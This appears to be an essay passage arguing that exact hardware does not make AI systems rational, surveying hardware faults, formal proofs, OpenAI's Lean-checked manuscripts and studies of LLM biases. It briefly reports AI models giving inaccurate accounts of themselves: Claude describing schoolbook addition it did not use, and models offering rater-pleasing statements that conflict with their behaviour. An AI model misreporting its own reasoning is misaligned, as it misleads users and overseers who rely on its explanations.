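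Interpreting a chatbot is harder when its statements conflict with its other behaviour. GPT-4 advised against stereotypes about women as managers, but its word associations still followed them. Dennett thought that what people say is normally the best evidence of what they believe, because evolution would not have produced communication unless it mostly passed on true beliefs. Language models learn to communicate differently, partly by producing answers that raters like. A model's denial that women are worse managers may be one of those answers, so it is weak evidence of how the model will rank women's job applications.

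## Whether exactness in the gates can pass to the whole system

The first two premises of the argument from exact hardware are that every logic gate is exact and that a running AI system consists only of gates at work. Engineers can check both by examining machines, and both are roughly true. The argument fails at a later step, and which step that is depends on what "logical" means.

### How exact the hardware is

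Processors sometimes miscalculate without anybody noticing. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they were finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. They called these cores "mercurial" because each ran most programs correctly and only occasionally gave a wrong result.

In the same year, Facebook's engineers described a program that had to calculate each file's size before decompressing it. One core gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. Records went missing from a database although nothing had crashed. AI developers have the same problem. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption.

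Turing would have called these errors of functioning. They are far too rare to explain why chatbots make false statements. A simple test for them is to run the chatbot on another machine, which should eliminate a false statement caused by a faulty core but usually not one that comes from the model's weights.

Round-off error also affects circuits that work correctly, even in very short sums. Programs commonly store fractions in binary with 53 significant digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the machine stores the nearest number it can and rounds again after each addition. This makes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 come to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The stored 0.2 is slightly too large and the stored 0.3 is too small by the same amount, so adding those two first gives exactly 0.5. A test for whether the two totals are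 equal returns "false", even though every gate has followed its truth table.

An AI system also contains parts that are not gates. Main memory usually stores each bit as an electric charge, and a robot has cameras and motors. This matters little, because nobody expects a system's good judgement to come from its memory cells.

### From the parts to the whole

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. Some inferences from parts to whole are good, though. If a wall contains 500 bricks of 2 kilograms each, its bricks weigh 1,000 kilograms in total, however they are arranged, because mass adds up. It does so only approximately. A helium nucleus has slightly less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately, because energy escapes when they bind.

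A wall made of red bricks is red, but a wall made of bricks that are easy to lift is not easy to lift, and box-shaped bricks can make a round tower. The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed that a property passes from the parts to the whole if it involves no hidden comparison, unlike "easy to lift", and does not depend on how the parts fit together, unlike shape.

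Some properties of logic gates also hold for the circuits built from them. If a truth table describes each gate, a much larger table that includes the bits in memory describes the whole circuit. But whether a circuit gives right answers depends on how its gates are connected. Five NAND gates can be connected to add two bits, but connecting them differently can give wrong sums.

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The chip used a built-in table to divide, and Intel's engineers had left five entries empty by mistake. As a result, it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The gates were doing what the design required, so another chip of the same design would have given the same wrong answer. Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips.

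The argument can also fail by equivocation, which means changing the sense of a word partway through. For example, it would be equivocation to conclude that riverbanks lend money because rivers have banks and banks lend money. Which of the two fallacies someone commits depends on what they mean by "logical".

| What "logical" means | Are the gates logical? | Does it pass from parts to whole? | Does a logical whole reason soundly? |
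|---|---|---|---|
| Describable by a truth table | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily. Assuming so is an equivocation. |
| Doing what it should do | Almost always | Not necessarily. Assuming so is a fallacy of composition. | Yes, if reasoning soundly is part of its job |
| Drawing only valid conclusions | No, they draw no conclusions | Yes, for a chain of inferences | Not if it starts from false premises |

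An orchestra illustrates the fallacy of composition. Every musician can play the sheet on her stand perfectly while half the sheets belong to a different symphony. Each musician then does what she should do but the orchestra does not, even though "doing what it should do" means the same thing in both cases.

A proof is valid if every step is valid, however many steps it has. If A implies B and B implies C, for example, then A implies C. This may explain some of the argument's appeal, because someone who thinks of each gate as making a small inference will naturally expect the whole chip to be a valid argument. But gates don't make inferences, and the same AND gate can represent either a valid diagnosis of measles or an invalid one.

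The last premise also includes the claim that whatever is logical wants sensible things. None of these meanings supports that claim, because none of them covers what is worth wanting.

### What exact gates settle

If a computer's gates work exactly, its wiring, program and inputs together determine its output. The program here includes stored data, such as a language model's weights, and the inputs include any random numbers a chatbot uses to pick its next word. But every working computer has exact gates, and working computers give very different outputs. Exact gates alone therefore do not determine what a computer outputs or whether that output is true.

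Even the wiring, program and inputs together do not determine whether a system's answer is true. A chatbot without a clock may say at both noon and midnight that the local pharmacy is open, and probably only the noon answer will be true.

Some of the inputs are easy to overlook. Developers can set a chatbot always to choose the most likely next word, which should make it give the same answer every time it is asked the same question. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same hundred or so words and word fragments, but then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

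The answers differed because of rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Because the sums are rounded, changing the order can change the totals slightly, which is enough to change the choice between two words that are almost equally likely. In this way, other users' requests affected where the chatbot said Feynman was born. When the researchers made the order the same every time, all 1,000 answers were identical.

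### Why computers are usually right

A possible defense of the argument is that computers are usually right. Banks rely on them to calculate interest and airlines to fly planes, with few errors, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of AI.

This is a good reason to trust a bank's interest calculations, but the hardware only partly explains the record. People specified what those programs should do, tested them on cases where they knew the answer, and corrected or abandoned the ones that failed. With a payroll program, thousands of employees can catch errors because they notice when their pay is too low. The programs people use every day became reliable through this long process of checking their behaviour and keeping the ones that worked.

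Without that selection, the same hardware gives much worse results. In 2015 a clerk used Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, to record an £8,000 transfer to a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen seemed to have frozen, so she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded £8,000 each time, for a total of £32,000. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Horizon's addition was correct, but the program should have recorded the transfer only once.

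Other people suffered much more from Horizon. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases that relied on its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, which was hard for a shopkeeper who could not inspect the program. Such a presumption is reasonable for a program with a good record, but dangerous if the only reason for it is that the program runs on a computer.

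AI systems can also earn trust through testing and selection, and their developers do both. But it is easier to say what a payslip should contain than how a chatbot should reply to an arbitrary question, so developers have less to test a chatbot against.

### How a proof can carry correctness upward

Besides testing, engineers can connect the levels with a refinement proof, which shows that every behaviour of a lower-level description is one that a higher-level specification allows. For the five-gate adder, an engineer can do this by checking that the output is the binary sum for all four pairs of input bits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, too many to try, so she would instead prove that each column is right if the carry into it is right.

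Refinement proofs can be joined. If the circuit does only what the processor's manual allows, and the program running on that processor does only what its specification allows, then the whole machine satisfies the program's specification. People leave out this link when they infer good behaviour directly from exact gates.

One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, which a team in Australia including Gerwin Klein and Gernot Heiser completed in 2009. It is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs may use the processor and the memory. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed description of how it should do it, and about 8,700 lines of C code. They then proved that the code does only what the detailed description allows, and that the description allows only what the specification allows. The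 proof, which a computer checked, took about 20 person-years and ran to some 200,000 lines.

For example, the 2009 specification let the kernel run any ready program next. The C code chooses by priority, and programs of equal priority take turns. The specification permits that method, so the code meets the specification. The whole proof implies that the kernel never crashes and never gets stuck in an endless loop while handling a request, which testing alone could not establish.

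But in proving this, the team assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, makes no mistakes. They also assumed that about 600 lines of code in a lower-level language were correct, that the kernel started up properly, and that the hardware worked. In 2013 researchers extended the proof down to the machine instructions for one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The exactness of the gates is part of the proof only through the assumption that the hardware works.

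The 2009 specification also didn't require the kernel to give every program a turn. The kernel could choose any program that was ready, so it could have run the same one for ever. The specification also didn't cover how long operations take, although a program can sometimes work out another program's secrets by timing them. The Spectre attacks, which researchers published in 2018, did this on processors that were working as designed. Even a perfect kernel doesn't correct errors in the programs it runs, such as a cash register program that multiplies prices instead of adding them.

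Within these limits, proofs of this kind seem to work. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had tested C compilers with randomly generated code and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers in everyday use. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. The researchers found a few errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but no wrong translation in the part that it did, after about six years of processor time.

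A refinement proof for a chatbot could show that the chip correctly carries out the multiplications and additions that turn a question into an answer. Proving that the answer is well supported would require a formal specification of what counts as a well-supported answer to any question a person might type, and nobody has written one.

### Proof checkers and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics seems the most promising subject for going further, because mathematicians can state many questions precisely. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel (unrelated to seL4) checks that every step of a proof follows the rules. It doesn't matter how anyone found the proof, so if a chatbot makes a hundred wrong attempts before a correct one, Lean will reject the hundred and accept the correct one.

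A checked proof shows that the formal statement holds, but not that it was the right statement to prove. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean can therefore prove that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that the minus sign had its usual meaning.

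Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced this difficulty when it assembled a test of 68 open mathematical problems. A Google project had already written formal versions of 50, and Epoch had an AI system write the other 18. Epoch concluded that a proof that passes Lean's checks can be trusted if the formal statement of the problem is right, but acknowledged that its own statements might contain errors.

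OpenAI provided a much larger example on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors.

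The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that the three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

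Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Students often put a plus or minus sign in the wrong place, but the mistake is surprising from a machine that is supposed to be logical by nature. The same model also wrote the manuscripts that passed Lean's checks, and there is no reason to think the hardware's gates were more exact when it wrote those.

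By late November, still only three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, perhaps partly because few people had read them closely. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, at a time when about 42 per cent of the main results had one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but expected some errors, possibly serious ones, among the rest. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Every argument in OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had come with a Lean proof.

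A Lean proof can be valid even when the written proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorized one equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean. It found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

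The same paper reports mismatches in a far more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down, together with a Lean version. At one point the written proof limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

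Choosing the statement was even harder for OpenAI's next big claim, announced on 26 October. This was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version was about a million lines long and the written one 1,147 pages, and that the five physicists who reviewed them did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

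In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the reviewers Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They judged OpenAI's first formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

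*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, objects that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the prize problem specifically excludes that kind unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. Running Lean again would not resolve this disagreement, because Woit disputes what the theorem amounts to, not whether its steps are valid.

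## What people expect of AI reasoning, and how AI systems do when tested

Researchers have studied what people expect of AI reasoning by having them play games against chatbots and predict what a computer would decide. Many participants expected machines to reason differently from people, though not always better. When tested, AI systems have scored anywhere from nearly perfect to far below chance, although they all ran on about equally exact hardware.

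### A guessing game against chatbots

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game for money. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average of the three numbers wins £3. Players who tie share the prize.

The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than about 67, and no player gains by choosing a higher number than that. If everyone realizes this, nobody chooses a number above 67, and the target can't be more than about 44. If everyone realizes that too, the target can't be more than about 30. After 11 such steps, only zero is left. Zero is the game's equilibrium, because if all three players choose it, none can do better by switching.

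But zero does not always win. If one player chooses 0 and the other two choose 10 and 50, the average is 20, the target is about 13, and the player who chose 10 wins. A sensible choice therefore depends on how far a player expects her opponents to reason. In earlier experiments, most people chose numbers well above zero.

Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The mean choice was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. The number of students who chose zero rose from three to 11. Six of those 11 explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number as everyone else, so that all three players could share the prize.

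The researchers had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, two months before the students played, and both chatbots chose 50. ChatGPT justified 50 as the middle of the range, and Claude as a balance between too high and too low. If all three players chose 50, the target would be 33, so even one step of the reasoning that the students expected would have ruled out 50. The students lost nothing by this mistaken expectation, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Both models are long out of date, so their choices don't show what a current model would do.

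The difference between 29 and 23 is not very secure. Every student faced people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they understood the game better by then. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant.

### Computer judges and the "machine heuristic"

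In six experiments, English and colleagues asked 2,664 Americans to predict the decisions of a human judge and an "autonomous computer". In the first four, a bus had killed a woman's dog and the Blue Bus Company was on trial. The only evidence was either that the company owned most of the buses in the area or that witnesses had seen a blue bus. In the second experiment, either the company owned 85 per cent of the buses or a witness who was right 85 per cent of the time blamed it.

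In all six experiments, participants expected the computer to be more likely than the human judge to act on such limited evidence. In the second experiment, they rated the likelihood of a conviction on a seven-point scale at 5.30 for the computer and 4.61 for the human judge. Participants who imagined deciding the case themselves gave a rating of 4.36. In the fifth experiment, participants also expected the computer to be more likely to reward a taxi company for rushing an injured woman to hospital, though the gap between the computer and the human was wider for punishments.

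Someone can predict that a computer will convict the company without expecting the computer to reason well. If the evidence makes it 85 per cent likely that the company is to blame, there is still a 15 per cent chance of punishing an innocent one, so the person may think the conviction rash. English and colleagues suggest that people believe computers cannot feel doubt.

Earlier work had found that people think the bus equally likely to be blue whether the evidence is a witness or the company's share of the buses, yet are much less willing to convict the company just because it owns most of them. English and colleagues originally thought that people would expect a computer to ignore this distinction. The first four experiments did not support the idea, but the fifth unexpectedly did. The sixth suggested that the difference came from cartoon pictures of the judges. Participants who saw the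 pictures expected the computer to prefer witnesses, as a person would, and those who read only text did not.

It is unclear whether the participants who read only text thought the computer reasoned well. A judge who cares only about probability should treat two pieces of evidence alike if they make guilt equally likely, so the participants may have seen the computer as rational. But they may instead have pictured a machine that handles numbers without understanding where they come from.

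Communication researchers call the more flattering expectation the "machine heuristic". *Machine heuristic* (2024) defines it as a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems, rooted in the old assumption that machines perform better. From three surveys with a total of 1,129 people, the paper derives a seven-item scale for how strongly someone relies on this shortcut. The descriptions of machines associated with it include "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

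Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short news post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed an AI version of the heuristic more strongly found the source more credible and the claim more accurate. Across all participants, however, the type of source made no significant difference. A difference appeared only among those who endorsed the heuristic strongly, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

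None of these studies shows whether people expect AI to be rational because its hardware is exact. A student who expected Claude to choose zero may have been thinking of exact circuits, but equally of chess computers or of all the textbooks a chatbot has learned from. Researchers could test this better by showing two groups of people the same sample of a system's answers. They would tell one group that the system runs on exact digital circuits and the other that it runs on noisy analogue ones, then ask both how far they trust its judgement on new questions.

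### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk." This one is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans and two colleagues found that people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones.

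In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 language models 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each by swapping the premises, replacing the key words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", or doing both. They compared problems where validity and believability agree with problems where they conflict.

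| | All problems | Validity and belief agree | Validity and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 61.7% | 75.4% |
| A program that always answers "invalid" | 52.5% | 78% | 26% |

Six of the 14 models were right more than 95 per cent of the time. Twelve did better when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion, and the average improvement across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. Poddar and colleagues take this as evidence of belief bias.

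For the weaker models, the evidence about belief bias is poorer than it looks. The researchers counted conclusions about blargs and zimons as unbelievable, so most of the problems on which validity and belief agree are invalid, and most of those on which they conflict are valid. As the last row shows, a program that called every argument invalid would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.3 tended to call arguments invalid, and accepted fewer than half of the valid ones. Gemma accepted too many arguments, which could explain why its bias seems to be reversed. Neither tendency can explain Gemini's results, because it judged nearly every argument correctly.

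*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all of them valid but with conclusions that contradict common beliefs. The models included several reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Users can set how much effort GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, puts into these steps. It scored 98.8 per cent at the medium setting and 69.2 per cent at the minimum. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, scored only 7.2 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

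The right answer to every problem in this test is "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would get full marks. The high scores are more convincing because the best models in Poddar and colleagues' test also rejected the invalid arguments. Not every model needs the extra steps. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored above 99 per cent on the Japanese problems with and without them.

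The reasoning steps do seem to help in other tests where a model has to set aside what it knows. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested chains of comparisons, such as "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C". Some chains reversed real facts, such as which American states have more people. Models did worse on the reversed chains when they answered at once, but recovered when given room to reason. Qwen3-32B needed more steps for items further apart in the chain.

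Belief bias in models may come from their training text. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the patterns of internal activity for "valid" and "plausible" are very similar, and that altering one affects judgements of the other. The paper suggests that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model sees few examples that would teach it to distinguish validity from plausibility. It does not test this explanation. If it is right, the mistake comes from a gap in the training text, and exact hardware reproduces it faithfully.

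Judging a finished argument is easier than changing one's mind, as Harman's distinction between implication and inference suggests. *DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that hold only until an exception appears. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will suppose that Tweety flies, but should abandon that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, the models showed a significant bias towards their earlier conclusions. Several correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still followed. An extended thinking mode suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

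### Probabilities and base rates

GPT-5 is better than most people at keeping its probabilities consistent with one another. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states, separately and in combination. They had GPT-5 take on the age, sex, education and region of each of 553 participants in turn.

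Probability theory sets limits on such answers. Biden's chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan can't be higher than his chance of winning Ohio, and the chances of opposite outcomes must add up to 100 per cent. People broke both rules. Some rated a combination as more likely than either of its parts, for example giving 40 per cent to Ohio, 50 per cent to Michigan and 60 per cent to both. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination above one of its parts but never above both, and its probabilities for opposite outcomes almost always added up to 100 per cent.

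Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and the study did not test whether GPT-5's were accurate.

In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of a man and estimated the chance that he was an engineer. Some were told that the description came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, others that it came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Their estimates were nearly the same in both cases. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave a problem of this kind to six language models. All six correctly gave lower estimates when there were only 30 engineers.

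But three of the six often just repeated the proportion given in the question, which is right only if the description reveals nothing about the man's job. The same shortcut in the cab problem would give 15 per cent, when the correct answer is 41 per cent. This is the opposite of the usual human mistake, so someone who checked only for the human mistake would miss it.

The models did much better than people on a simpler test in the same study. Suppose a die has four green faces and two red ones, and a player guesses the colour of each roll. Many people guess green about two-thirds of the time, to match the die, and are right on about 56 per cent of rolls (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). If they always guessed green, they would be right on about 67 per cent. In the study's version of this problem, all six models chose the better strategy, compared with 30 per cent of people.

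Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in more than 5,000 trials. Both did about as well as people on a base-rate problem, though they reasoned more rigidly. When asked to judge the competence and morality of an imaginary person who had given the same kind of answer as they had, the models condemned that person, as people had done in an earlier study. A system can apparently follow Bayes' rule and still fault someone else for following it.

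It is still uncertain whether newer models are generally less biased. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews work on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number that happened to come up. Two of the studies it cites found less anchoring in reasoning models. A third found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number.

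### Framing and consistent choices

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22 per cent chose the first programme, under which 400 people would die for certain. A difference in choices caused by the wording, when the options are the same, is called a framing effect.

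Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles with gains and losses to 20 language models and 360 people. They also varied the order of the options and whether a model had to explain its choice. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks the option with the highest average payoff.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the imaginary player, where 1 is a perfect match. The wording and the order of the options hardly affected their choices. For leading conversational models, which answer without long reasoning, the correlation was below 0.5, and both wording and order made a large difference. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the imaginary player's, but people were much less sensitive to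 wording than the conversational models.

The human figure is probably unfair to people, since Ge and colleagues chose gambles that tend to make people depart from the standard. They also used only three basic pairs of gambles. The standard is about money, whereas instrumental rationality is about whatever the agent wants. A woman who needs £50 for tonight's train home has good reason to prefer a certain £50 to a 70 per cent chance of £100, even though the gamble pays £70 on average. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the more general point in the title of a comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

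Asking models for reasons did not reliably help either. Most conversational models came closer to the imaginary player when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but often moved away again when asked for a mathematical one. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking for mathematics may only make a model write more if it lacks the relevant training.

Giving models more information doesn't reliably remove the effect of wording either. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer directly, and let them open cards with further details about the options. Reading cards narrowed the gap between answers to the gain and loss wordings in most models. But in a balanced comparison of 18 combinations of model and number of cards, the gap shrank to within 10 percentage points in only two. The wording still affected answers in ten, and the other six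 results were inconclusive. Two of the models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

A model may also show a framing effect because it recognizes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on framing problems with and without naming the effect. When the effect wasn't named, the model took the certain option almost every time under both wordings, so there was hardly any effect. When it was named, the rate of choosing the certain option differed between wordings by 62 percentage points on the classic problem, compared with about 50 for people, and by 79 points on newly invented problems. The model had apparently learned what the effect is and produced it when the prompt named it. Famous experiments appear often in the text models learn from, so a model's results on such problems may be poor evidence of how it chooses elsewhere.

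Economists also test whether a series of choices could come from one stable set of preferences. Suppose a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money. If she later buys pears when apples would have cost less, her choices are inconsistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that in 2023 GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on a scale of such consistency, where 1 is perfect, and outscored people in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the ChatGPT that chose 50 in the guessing game, so consistent choices evidently don't guarantee good reasoning about other players. The paper also reports a 2025 finding that consistency drops substantially when a prompt assigns the model a role, such as "biotechnology expert".

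*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested were coherent about the economic content of choices between investments, much like the agents in textbooks. A rational chooser should also ignore features with no economic importance, and the paper treats whether the models did so as a separate question. That question may matter more to users, because an adviser with orderly preferences is little help if its recommendation depends on which fund the customer mentions first.

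### How a language model adds

The chips that run language models contain circuits that add exactly. But when a user types "36 + 59", these circuits normally perform billions of operations on the model's weights to produce an answer, rather than adding 36 and 59 directly.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, does such sums. They looked for patterns of activity inside the model that affected its answer, then suppressed or changed some of them to check their effects. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarizes the result as two pathways, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit.

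For 36 + 59, the steps are roughly these.

1. The first pathway combines "about 36" with "about 60" and puts the sum somewhere in the low nineties.
2. The second pathway uses only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. If the estimate allows anything from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the next column. People explain addition that way in the text the model learned from, but the model had used a different method. The same gates, each operating exactly, produced both the correct sum and the false explanation.

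Other researchers have found related methods. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that in a wide range of models, separate groups of artificial neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units digits of an answer. When the researchers changed the activity of the units group, only the last digit changed. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), some models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by combining angles. Similarly, moving a clock's hour hand five hours on from 8 gives 1 without any carrying.

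These methods suggest how a model can get a sum wrong on a chip that makes no arithmetic errors. If the first pathway's estimate for 36 + 59 were ten too high, the model would answer 105, with the last digit still correct. The wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue is off only in the hundreds digit. A model with a separate group of neurons for each digit could easily make that kind of mistake.

Many chatbots can now avoid the problem by writing and running a short program, so that the chip's exact addition works directly on the user's numbers. But the model still has to write the right program, and that is easy to get wrong in the cab problem.

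### Research mathematics and the effect of training

The most impressive results are in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The system then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared that the tier could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

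The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch revised the test in between. Its June 2026 update addressed errors that the question writers and checkers had made in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The test also checks final answers rather than proofs, and a model can sometimes reach a right answer by an argument that would not convince a mathematician. Even so, a score this high on problems this hard is strong evidence of mathematical ability, and it shows that machines built from simple gates can do such work.

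The systems that solved only 5 per cent of the problems in July 2025 also ran on exact gates, so the later result does not support the argument that exact hardware makes an AI system rational. If exact gates were enough for good mathematical reasoning, the earlier systems should have done just as well. The main changes over the 14 months between the two results were to the models and their training, along with the amount of computation available to them.

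Ge and colleagues' gambles allow a closer comparison, because some of the models they tested come in pairs. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, both from the Allen Institute for AI, have the same number of weights and started from the same base model. Only the Think version was trained for mathematical reasoning, and it chose far more consistently. The difference was even larger between a conversational and a mathematical version of Qwen, where only the conversational version chose almost at random between losses. Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training appears to be the key difference between their two groups of models.

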